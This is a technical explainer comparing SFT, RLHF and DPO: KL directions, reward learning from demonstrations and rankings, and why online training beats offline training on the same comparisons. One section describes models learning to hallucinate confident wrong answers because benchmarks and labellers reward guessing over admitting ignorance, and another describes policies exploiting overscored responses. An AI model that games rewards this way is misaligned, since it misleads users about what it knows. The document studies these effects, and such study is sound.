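SFT and RLHF minimise KL divergence in opposite directions, the same two that matter in distillation. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL, KL(π_data ‖ π), where π_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π_opt is the optimal policy for that objective. Forward KL mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs that are common under the target distribution, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for producing outputs that are rare under the target.

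The direction of the divergence matters only when the policy can't match its target. If it can, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at the same policy. The rise from 70% to 99% therefore comes from changing the target from π_data to π_opt, and would happen with either direction.

To see the effect of the direction alone, suppose a target distribution contains two equally good answers, A and B, and a bad answer, C. Suppose also that a small model can represent only the two policies in the table.

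| | A | B | C | Forward KL from target | Reverse KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow policy, which nearly always gives a good answer but almost never gives B. Xiao and colleagues use this difference to explain why SFT does worse than RLHF in practice, although they accept that both would reach the same optimum with unlimited data and computing.

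The narrow policy is clearly better for a user who wants one good answer, but it may not be for someone who wants ten different story ideas. Reward maximisation without a KL penalty narrows the policy even further. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among responses tied for the top score, even if the reward model were perfect. They list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which researchers have seen reward maximisation make text less fluent or less varied.

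### Learning a reward from behaviour

A reward function can be learned from demonstrations as well as from comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, then trains a policy on that reward.

A reward can apply to situations that the demonstrations never covered. A policy that copies a good driver has no example to follow when the car is near the edge of the road. But if the reward inferred from the same driving favours staying near the middle of the lane and avoiding collisions, it can be used to score any position on the road. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can then produce a policy that steers the car back. Similarly, a reward for making only claims found in the source document can be applied to summaries that nobody has written yet. This works only if the inferred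 reward is based on the features that matter.

Demonstrations often leave the expert's goals unclear. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, where the expert always chooses *a*. A reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for both *b* and *c* fits this behaviour, even if *c* is far better than *b*. If action *a* later stops working, this reward gives no reason to choose *c* over *b*. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes every action optimal. And if the demonstrator makes mistakes, a reward that makes the demonstrations look optimal rewards the mistakes too.

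Rankings remove much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave about the reward. Ranking one behaviour above another rules out any reward function that scores them equally. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would eliminate more than 99% of them. They assume error-free comparisons and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Human comparisons of similar answers are noisier and much less varied, so RLHF needs many more comparisons.

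*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) shows how much rankings can help in a simple setting. Two algorithms learned from the same flawed demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds, each with 36 squares and four features. When the number of demonstrations increased from two to 30, the average loss of an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the rankings fell only from 3.51 to 3.16, while the loss of an algorithm that used them fell from 1.80 to 0.006.

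### When a policy can beat its demonstrators

A policy trained on a learned reward can outperform its demonstrators if the reward's error is small enough relative to how far the demonstrators fall short of the best possible behaviour. The argument is simplest when each response receives a single score.

Let V⋆(π) be a policy's average target reward and V(π) its average learned reward. Suppose that the learned reward is within e of the target reward for every response, and that training finds a policy π̂ whose average learned reward is within o of the highest possible. If π⋆ is the best policy under the target reward, then

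V⋆(π̂) ≥ V(π̂) − e ≥ V(π⋆) − o − e ≥ V⋆(π⋆) − o − 2e

The first and last steps each switch between the two rewards, which costs at most e. The middle step holds because no policy, including π⋆, has a learned reward more than o above that of π̂. The trained policy is therefore certain to beat the demonstrators if

V⋆(π⋆) − V⋆(demonstrators) > 2e + o

The left side is the demonstrators' shortfall. Brown and colleagues prove a similar condition for tasks with many steps:

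J(π⋆) − J(demonstrators) > f + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here J is the total target reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, and e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The learned reward must be a weighted sum of features, which can come from a neural network, and the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1. The trained policy and the best policy each accumulate a total for every feature, and f is the largest difference between their totals for any one feature. The proof splits the difference in J between the two policies into a part due to their features, which is at most f, and a part due to errors in the reward, which is at most 2e per step. With γ = 0.99, the condition multiplies e by 200. A reward model that scores the whole response once avoids this multiplication.

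In the example of good and careless answers, suppose a good answer has a target reward of 1 and a careless one has 0. The demonstrators average 0.7, so their shortfall is 0.3. Even with perfect optimisation (o = 0), the condition requires every error to be below 0.15. This is stricter than necessary if good and careless answers are the only options, because any reward model that scores good answers higher will improve the policy.

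The caution makes sense once the policy can give answers absent from the demonstrations. Suppose one such answer has a target reward of 0.5. If the reward model's errors can be as large as 0.3, it might score this answer 0.8 and the good answer 0.7. A policy that maximises the learned reward would then always give the new answer, and its average target reward would be 0.5, below the demonstrators' 0.7.

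It is hard to know whether a real system meets the condition. The error e is the largest over all possible responses, including strange ones that no labeller has compared, and training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, even when those scores are too high. A KL penalty makes very unusual responses less likely, but it also keeps the policy further from the highest learned reward, which increases o. Better demonstrations also make the condition harder to meet, since they leave a smaller shortfall. The theorem explains how RLHF could beat its demonstrators, but it doesn't show that any particular language model will.

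Brown and colleagues trained policies that outperformed the demonstrations they learned from in most of the games and robot simulations tested. They first trained a policy to copy flawed demonstrations, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. Since more noise usually made the behaviour worse, they could rank the results by noise level without asking people to judge them. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train a new policy. The new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs. In the game Beam Rider it scored 7,220, while the best demonstration scored 2,216 and ordinary imitation averaged 1,269. In Pong it did much worse than the average demonstration.

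The theorem is most favourable when demonstrators fall far short of the best possible performance, as they did in these tests, where they were partly trained agents. People who write answers for a commercial assistant are probably much closer to the best that a reward model can recognise.

### Facts that the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk about why language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. In an example reported by The Decoder, a training question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the correct answer is "Solo". If the model learned this during pretraining, SFT teaches it to answer questions with facts it already has. If it did not, SFT teaches it to give a title without any basis for choosing one, a habit that produces invented titles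 on other questions.

The people who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has learned. They can write some answers that admit ignorance, which teaches the model how to say "I don't know", but they can't tell which questions it should answer that way. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model copies the answers of a larger one that knows more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out how a reward could help. The model answers the question itself and receives a high score for a correct answer, a lower one for admitting ignorance and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose that a correct answer scores a more than "I don't know", and a wrong answer scores c less. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing has the higher expected score when

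p · a > (1 − p) · c, or p > c / (a + c)

With a = 1 and c = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Nobody needs to know in advance which facts the model has learned, because its success rate determines which behaviour scores better. This requires the model to have some internal signal of its own uncertainty, and larger models seem to have one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

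The same formula shows how a reward can make hallucination worse. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", then c = 0, and guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks grade models this way. On such benchmarks, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can have the same grading problem if the checker gives wrong answers and honest refusals both zero.

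In RLHF, the labellers' choices determine a, the reward gap between a correct answer and "I don't know", and c, the gap between "I don't know" and a false answer. According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that a reward model trained on rankings does not show how much better one answer is than another. This is only partly true, because under the Bradley-Terry model the size of a reward gap depends on how consistently people choose, though consistency isn't the same as importance. Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, which makes a about 2.9. If they recognise false answers well enough to prefer "I don't know" to them 95% of the time, then c is also about 2.9, and the model should guess when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If many false answers fool them and the figure is only 60%, then c is about 0.4, and a 12% chance is enough. If they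 usually prefer the confident falsehood, c is negative and the model should always guess.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models therefore learn to score invented answers above admissions of ignorance.

Experiments give Schulman's argument some support. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and others that fine-tuning on new facts can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. They also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

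Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining also causes guessing, without any SFT, even when the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. One objection in the comments on Goldberg's essay was that fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, so it may teach the missing fact. Goldberg's argument allows for this, but memorising one film title doesn't help the model with the next question, where a habit of answering without knowing the answer does harm.

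Another commenter pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT evaluation, the SFT models hallucinated less than the RLHF models. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model, where the difference was smaller than RLHF's advantages on other measures. The evaluation is also a poor test of Schulman's argument, which concerns questions the model must answer from memory, because it counted invented details in tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts.

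The argument gives a good reason to expect SFT to encourage guessing, but a much weaker reason to expect RLHF to stop it. It also suggests a possible advantage of online over offline training. In a fixed comparison, a correct answer written by someone else may be preferred to "I don't know" even if the model has no way of knowing the answer, so DPO can teach guessing for the same reason as SFT. Online training scores the model's own guesses, many of which will be wrong. This difference can't explain much of online training's advantage on Reddit summaries, because those prompts also contain the facts.

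### Bayesian updating or imitation of the winners?

Two interpretations of the RLHF objective suggest different limits on how far a policy can improve on its data. Korbak and colleagues treat RLHF as Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution and reweights it according to the evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of a response, and the optimal policy is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

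On this reading, defining a better distribution is a separate problem from getting a model to produce it. In the example with 70% good answers, a developer could sample from the SFT model, keep every good answer and keep a careless one with probability exp(−4), or 1.8%, drawing again after each rejection. This requires about 1.4 samples per answer and gives 99% good answers without further training, so the improvement comes entirely from the reward. Reinforcement learning builds the improvement into the model, so the developer no longer needs to discard samples.

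Under the Bayesian reading, a policy can do much better than the average demonstration, but only with responses that the reference model could already produce. This limit is fairly loose, because a language model gives some probability to an enormous number of texts that no demonstrator wrote, including new combinations of steps that each appeared somewhere in its training data. If one of these texts is better than every demonstration and the reward model scores it accurately, the optimal policy will favour it.

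Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their reasons are that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes the model collapse, and that other methods of approaching a target distribution work without reinforcement learning. This is a fair case against treating reinforcement learning as essential, but the other methods still need something that makes the target better than the reference model. With a constant reward, the RLHF target is the reference model, so minimising the divergence from it brings no improvement.

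The comparison with Bayesian inference is also loose in practice. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a single human comparison, and β = 0.25 raises these odds to the fourth power, as if four independent comparisons had all favoured the same response. The developer chooses β, so the labellers' judgements alone do not determine the strength of the evidence. Real training runs also stop before they reach the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. The penalty gives a higher learned reward at that divergence, but no more target reward.

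Xiao and colleagues instead describe RLHF as imitation of the preferred responses. They start with a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)), which is the optimal policy at β = 1, and fit r by minimising the forward KL from the distribution of preferred responses. The loss is

E[−r(x, y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y))]

The sum over all responses is impossible to compute, so they replace the reference model with the two responses in each comparison, giving each a probability of one half. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes

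E[−r(x, y_w) + log(exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l)))] = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The usual reward-model loss fits a distribution to the preference data, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to match that distribution by minimising the reverse KL. If this procedure were exactly equivalent to imitating the preferred responses, RLHF at β = 1 would reproduce the mix of those responses and could improve on them only by failing to copy them exactly.

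In the earlier example, the substitution lets the trained model give a higher share of good answers than the preferred responses contain. About 80% of the preferred responses are good, and fitting them exactly would need a reward gap of 0.52. The reward-model loss instead recovers the gap of 1 that generated the labellers' choices, which gives 86% good answers at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25.

Xiao and colleagues' own results suggest the same. A perfect imitator of the preferred responses should win half of its comparisons with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO models won 58% for summaries and 59% for dialogue. Xiao and colleagues' own method, designed to imitate the preferred responses, won 60% and 65%. They attribute such gains to reverse KL, which concentrates the policy on the better responses, though GPT-4's judgments may also reflect features of style that have little to do with quality.

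The Bayesian reading therefore explains more accurately how RLHF can outperform its data. However, it describes only the optimum of the objective, which DPO shares when its implied reward matches the reward model's. So this reading can explain why comparisons improve on demonstrations, but not why online training beats offline training on the same comparisons.

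## Why a reward model should add nothing in theory, and the tests showing that it does

It is strange that online training beats offline training on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues explain why with a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let P be people's preferences, D the comparisons that people made, and r a reward model computed from D. Then

I(P; r) ≤ I(P; D)

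where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Whatever a developer computes from D, it can't reveal more about P than D already does.

Sampling from the policy doesn't change this. The responses are new, but the reward model labels them, so the labels also come from D. Pretraining supplies other knowledge, but both methods start from the same SFT model.

The inequality limits what a learner with unlimited computing power could find out. A real training run may fall far short of that limit. For example, a solved Sudoku contains no information that the unsolved puzzle lacked, but it is much easier to use. Swamy and colleagues therefore also prove that, under certain assumptions, online and offline training would end at the same policy.

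### Two equivalence theorems

Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference model. Instead of subtracting a KL penalty, reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y | x)], which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Offline training uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss:

L_direct = −E[log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x))]

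This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model. By the theorem, the policy π̂ that minimises this loss is also the policy produced by training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

The proof has two steps. The reward-model loss is the same formula with r in place of log π. If the available reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies, both methods search the same set for the minimum of the same function, so the best reward model is r̂ = log π̂. Reinforcement learning then maximises

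E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π) = E[log π̂(y | x) − log π(y | x)] = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

which reaches its highest value, zero, at π = π̂.

Suppose people compare responses A and B 100 times and A wins 70. The reward model learns a reward gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85, and reinforcement learning turns this into odds of 7:3 in favour of A. Offline training sets log π(A) − log π(B) to 0.85, which gives the same 7:3 odds directly.

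Theorem 2.3 brings back the reference model, with β = 1. Let π_dpo be the policy that minimises the DPO loss. That loss is the same formula again, now with log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so log(π_dpo/π_ref) must equal r̂ up to a constant for each prompt. The RLHF objective becomes

E[r̂(x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = constant − KL(π ‖ π_dpo)

and its maximum is at π_dpo. If the reference model gives A odds of 9:1, both methods raise them to 21:1.

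Both theorems require that the reward models and the policies can express the same functions, and that each stage of training finds the exact optimum. Neither requires a large dataset or one that covers the possible responses well. Theorem 2.3 also requires realisability, which here means that the policy class contains both π_dpo and the best policy without a reference model. Without realisability, DPO finds the policy in the class that best fits the comparisons, while reinforcement learning finds the one with the lowest reverse KL, and these can differ.

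The proofs also assume that each loss has a single minimum. Swamy and colleagues note that the argument extends to sets of minima, but this extended result is much weaker, because two methods can share a set of optimal policies and still reliably end at different ones. A finite set of comparisons usually leaves many policies tied for the lowest loss.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a policy that minimises the DPO loss but that RLHF can't produce. The reference model gives responses A and B with 50% probability each and never gives C. The only comparison prefers A to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so any policy that sometimes gives A and never gives B achieves the lowest possible loss, even if it gives C 90% of the time. RLHF can't produce a policy that gives C, because C has a reference probability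 of zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the solutions of RLHF are a strict subset of those of DPO.

The word "strict" depends on that exact zero, which a language model's output layer does not produce. If the reference model gave C even a tiny probability, a reward model could fit the one comparison and also give C a very high score, and RLHF would then favour C too. So the example doesn't refute the equivalence for real language models, but it shows that the comparisons may leave most of the policy undetermined. The outcome then depends on details of training that the theorems don't cover.

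### When the model classes are too small

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of realisability but still assumes exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons. Which method performs better then depends on which model is too limited.

| | Reward models can express the target reward | Reward models cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policies can express the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
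| Policies cannot | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case, but equal if the two classes match |

If the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, RLHF can still learn the right reward and then find the best available policy for it, while DPO may choose a worse one. DPO has the advantage when the reward class is too small to contain the true reward, because RLHF then trains the policy on a distorted reward, while DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. InstructGPT's reward model could have been too small in this sense, since it had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion.

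When the reward-model and policy classes match, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, whether or not the classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both when the matching classes are too small. This doesn't explain the experimental results, because their version of online DPO labels new samples according to people's true preferences, and a reward model trained on the old comparisons can't supply that new information.

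### The controlled experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the predicted tie while matching the theorems' assumptions as closely as they could. They fine-tuned Pythia models on about 117,000 summaries of Reddit posts. For offline training, they then ran DPO on about 92,900 human comparisons of summaries. For online training, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same fine-tuned model and replacing only the output layer. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. Both methods used the same learning rate, β and number of gradient steps.

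GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 test posts, and the results cover three training runs with different random seeds. Online training had a higher win rate than offline training. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the preference data, the online win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher. With 600 posts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. More preference data did not narrow the gap within the range tested, so offline training was not simply short of data there.

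Swamy and colleagues also ran online DPO from the finished offline DPO model and compared it with a second epoch of offline training. Online training again did better, so the reward model could improve a policy that had already trained on every comparison. Poor tuning doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because they spent a lot of time tuning the offline settings and their offline scores are well above those in earlier work.

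This experiment is "online" only in a weak sense. The starting policy wrote all its summaries before DPO began, and training then used that fixed batch. The improvement therefore didn't depend on drawing new samples as the policy changed.

The online method also differs from the RLHF in the theorems because it labels summaries by ranking their learned rewards. If two summaries' rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one should win 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, but in a ranking it always wins. Training on these labels pushes DPO to separate the two summaries further than the reward gap justifies, much as a lower β would. Some of the gain could therefore come from moving further from the SFT model.

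Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had earlier controlled for that distance by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people to relabel four public datasets. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies either directly on these labels or online, against a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same labels. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the winning and losing responses.

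At a given KL divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for Chat Arena, a collection of votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The offline results come from many combinations of learning rate, penalty and training length, while the online results come from only one, so unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

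### Whether on-policy samples are valuable in themselves

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling itself matters. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, because a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels the new samples. They add that one could in principle compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling, by working backwards from the end of every possible response.

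This objection rests on argument rather than experiment, and it is not very strong. No algorithm can work through every possible response, so a practical one has to choose which responses to learn from, and that choice may matter even if it adds no information.

In their most useful experiment, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, including its prompts, responses and labels. Training a new policy on the batches in their original order reproduced the online run. They then trained on the same data in shuffled order, with several settings of the learning rate and penalty. On most of the datasets, the result was hardly better than ordinary offline training. The ordered and shuffled runs used the same data, so neither the information in it nor its coverage of possible responses can explain the difference. The runs differed in whether each response came from something like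 the current policy when the policy learned from it.

The result did not hold in every test. On Chat Arena, shuffled data came close to matching online training. It also did about as well as online training when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winner. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the disadvantage of shuffled data shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also shrank, but more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for today's much larger models.

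Tang and colleagues' measurements also suggest why online training produced better responses. After offline training, the policy's own probabilities identified the winner in 60% to 70% of the original comparisons. The online policies' probabilities did so slightly less than half the time, yet these policies wrote better responses. Offline training also made the winning responses less probable than under the SFT model. The loss allows this because it depends on the gap between the winner and the loser, which also grows when both become less probable but the loser falls faster.

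When both responses in a training pair lose probability, that probability goes to other responses, and offline training involves no test of whether those are any good. In Xu and colleagues' example, 90% of the probability ended up on a response that was in none of the comparisons. If the training pairs come from the current policy, a bad response that becomes more probable soon appears in a pair, and a good enough reward model can then give it a low score. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that fresh samples expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons can miss, though they think online training reshapes what a model already produces more than it adds to it.

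Such feedback should be more useful when the model rarely gives good responses at the start. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found this pattern in toy problems and language-model experiments. On-policy sampling generally helped when the reference model rarely gave the highest-reward responses, while offline supervised methods could work well when it already gave them often.

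In the three-response example, the best-scoring answer, C, appears in only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference model, and that share stays fixed in an offline dataset. If training raises C's probability to 20%, C appears in 36% of newly sampled pairs, so the policy gets many more chances to learn that C scores well.

Tajwar and colleagues were also surprised that on-policy methods did better with the same preference data. They attribute the difference to how quickly on-policy training can concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses, as minimising reverse KL does. Other methods that actively lower the probability of bad responses can do the same.

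### How fresh the samples need to be

When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data slightly, performance stayed the same, and it fell sharply only with heavier shuffling. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) supports this with a more practical test, in which the model that writes the samples receives the policy's new parameters only periodically. This semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Fully online DPO had a 56.6% higher win rate than offline DPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. This is good evidence that fresh samples help, but the comparison tested how often to refresh them, not the information puzzle.

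Swamy and colleagues' single batch is consistent with this explanation if it was on-policy enough for a short training run. Tang and colleagues' attempts to build a better offline dataset also support it. In one attempt, they took both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which was far better than the SFT model, but offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, so closeness to the starting policy mattered more than response quality.

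Constantly refreshing the training data can also be worse than using a single batch. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's scores on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points on average, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. The suggested cause is that continual training against an external reward model amplified that model's biases.

*CroCo* and Swamy and colleagues use "offline" differently, so their results may not conflict, although they appear to. The offline data in *CroCo* consists of the model's own responses, which a reward model scored once, before training. Swamy and colleagues call almost the same procedure online. The two results are compatible if one batch of the model's own responses helps and continual scoring by a poorly matched reward model does not.

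### Whether online training is easier to optimise

The theorems assume exact optimisation, so online training might do better just because it gets closer to the optimum. Xu and colleagues compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with an iterative version that trains on new samples from the model. The table shows some of their results. The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the scores came from models that were not used in training. The coding tests used Code Llama with 34 billion parameters.

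| Method | Dialogue reward | Safe answers | Helpfulness in the safety test | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

PPO did best on three of the four measures and almost matched iterative DPO on the fourth. In direct comparisons of the dialogue models, GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

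Iterative DPO helps separate the effect of new samples from the optimiser's. On the dialogue reward, it closes about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO, so new samples may explain more of PPO's advantage there than the optimiser does. For helpfulness, it closes none of the gap. *Humanline* (2025) summarises other work in which online DPO closed much but not all of the gap with PPO, and PPO on static data did about as well as offline DPO. These results also suggest that the source of the data usually matters more than the optimiser.

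The coding results are less relevant to the puzzle because the reward for a new program came from running test cases, which gave new information about whether the program worked. Iterative DPO also used test results and still did worse than the SFT model, so accurate labels on fresh samples are not always enough to improve a model.

Xu and colleagues also show that poor tuning can make PPO look worse than it is. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, PPO with a small batch size reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. After changes that included a much larger batch, PPO reached 44.4%. Some early results in DPO's favour may therefore reflect poorly tuned PPO.

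Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both methods, so the optimiser can't explain the 10 to 12 point difference between them. They also considered whether redundant samples make a good policy easier to find, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier to solve. If so, adding more of them should help further. To test this, they had the policy answer the SFT dataset's prompts as well, and labelled the new responses with the reward model. By their count this nearly tripled the training data, but it barely improved the win rate.

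This is fair evidence that redundant samples don't keep helping, but weak evidence about whether the original batch made the search easier. The benefit could have levelled off before the extra data was added, or the policy may already have learned most of what it could from this reward model.

Another of their results suggests that optimisation does matter. To check that online training was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they combined each policy's fit to the human comparisons and its divergence from the reference model into one score. An extra round of online training improved this score over that of the offline DPO policy. Offline training uses the same comparisons directly, so it had apparently not reached the best policy available.

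### Whether reward models make better use of varied data

Developers often train reward models on a wider range of data than they use for DPO, and the human annotators in this experiment compared summaries from many models. If a reward model learns more from varied data than a policy does, online training should lose its advantage when the data is narrow.

To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the SFT model write both summaries in every pair and asked GPT-4o to pick the winner. They trained the reward model and the offline DPO policy on these choices. Online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy still raised the win rate, so some gain is possible without varied data. But they report a second epoch of offline DPO only for the main experiment, not for this dataset, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

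In the same test, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT model, largely losing the advantage it had in the main experiment. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online training here amounts to relabelling the SFT model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

We would also expect this result if the advantage came from on-policy data, because the offline pairs were now on-policy too, at least at the start of training. An advantage in learning from varied data would lead to the same result. We can't tell from this test which explanation is right, partly because it also replaced the human labellers with GPT-4o, the model that judged the final summaries. The result is harder to reconcile with the explanation Swamy and colleagues prefer, that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. If that were the main cause, online training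 should have kept a clear lead here too.

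## Whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Checking that two primes multiply to a given number takes one multiplication, while finding the primes from their product can take a very long search. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues think it explains why online training beats offline training on the same comparisons. A reward model only has to learn to recognise a good answer, while offline DPO has to learn from the same data how to produce one.

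Their hypothesis holds only if the target reward is simpler than the best policy for it, and simpler functions take fewer comparisons to learn. Training a reward model then finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning searches for the best policy under that reward. RLHF therefore searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches every policy the network can represent.

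Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Learning the reward only requires comparisons showing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without passing through a wall, while learning the policy requires comparisons that show the best direction in every square.

In classical learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a network could represent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them were optimal for a simple reward, searching only those would cut the number of comparisons needed about tenfold. In their classic 2000 argument for learning rewards, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed there are far fewer candidate rewards than policies. That isn't true in RLHF, because the reward model and the policy are almost the same network. Swamy and colleagues reply that large networks tend to learn simple functions from few examples,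 even when they could represent much more complicated ones. This is plausible, but they don't measure the complexity of the reward for a good summary or of the best policy for that reward.

### Theorem 3.1

Let S be a set of simple rewards, and let Π(S) be the policies that are optimal for some reward in S when reinforcement learning also rewards entropy. RLHF finds the reward r̂ in S that best fits the comparisons, then finds the best policy for it, π_rlhf. Alternatively, one could search Π(S) directly for the policy π_sim whose log-probabilities, used as rewards, best fit the comparisons. By Theorem 3.1,

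π_rlhf = π_sim

provided that the network can represent the exact optimal policy for r̂, and that log π_sim is itself a reward in S.

To prove this, suppose the two policies differ. Since π_sim is the best fit in Π(S), log π_sim fits the comparisons better than log π_rlhf. But log π_rlhf equals r̂ apart from a constant for each prompt, so it fits exactly as well as r̂. Then log π_sim is a reward in S that fits better than r̂, which contradicts the choice of r̂.

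RLHF is therefore equivalent to offline training that considers only a restricted set of policies. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first. However, the theorem holds for any set of rewards that meets its conditions, even very complicated ones, so it provides no evidence that real reward models are simple.

### What a DPO policy has to encode

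The equivalence theorems in the previous section rely on a one-to-one mapping between rewards and policies, where rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt count as the same. But a reward and its matching policy can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to assign a probability to every token in it, and good probabilities depend on what is likely to follow.

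The function that does this is the Q-function, which gives the value of each possible next token. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π_opt(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · exp(Q(yₜ)/β)

For the last token, Q is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

Q(yₜ) = β · log E[exp(Q(yₜ₊₁)/β)]

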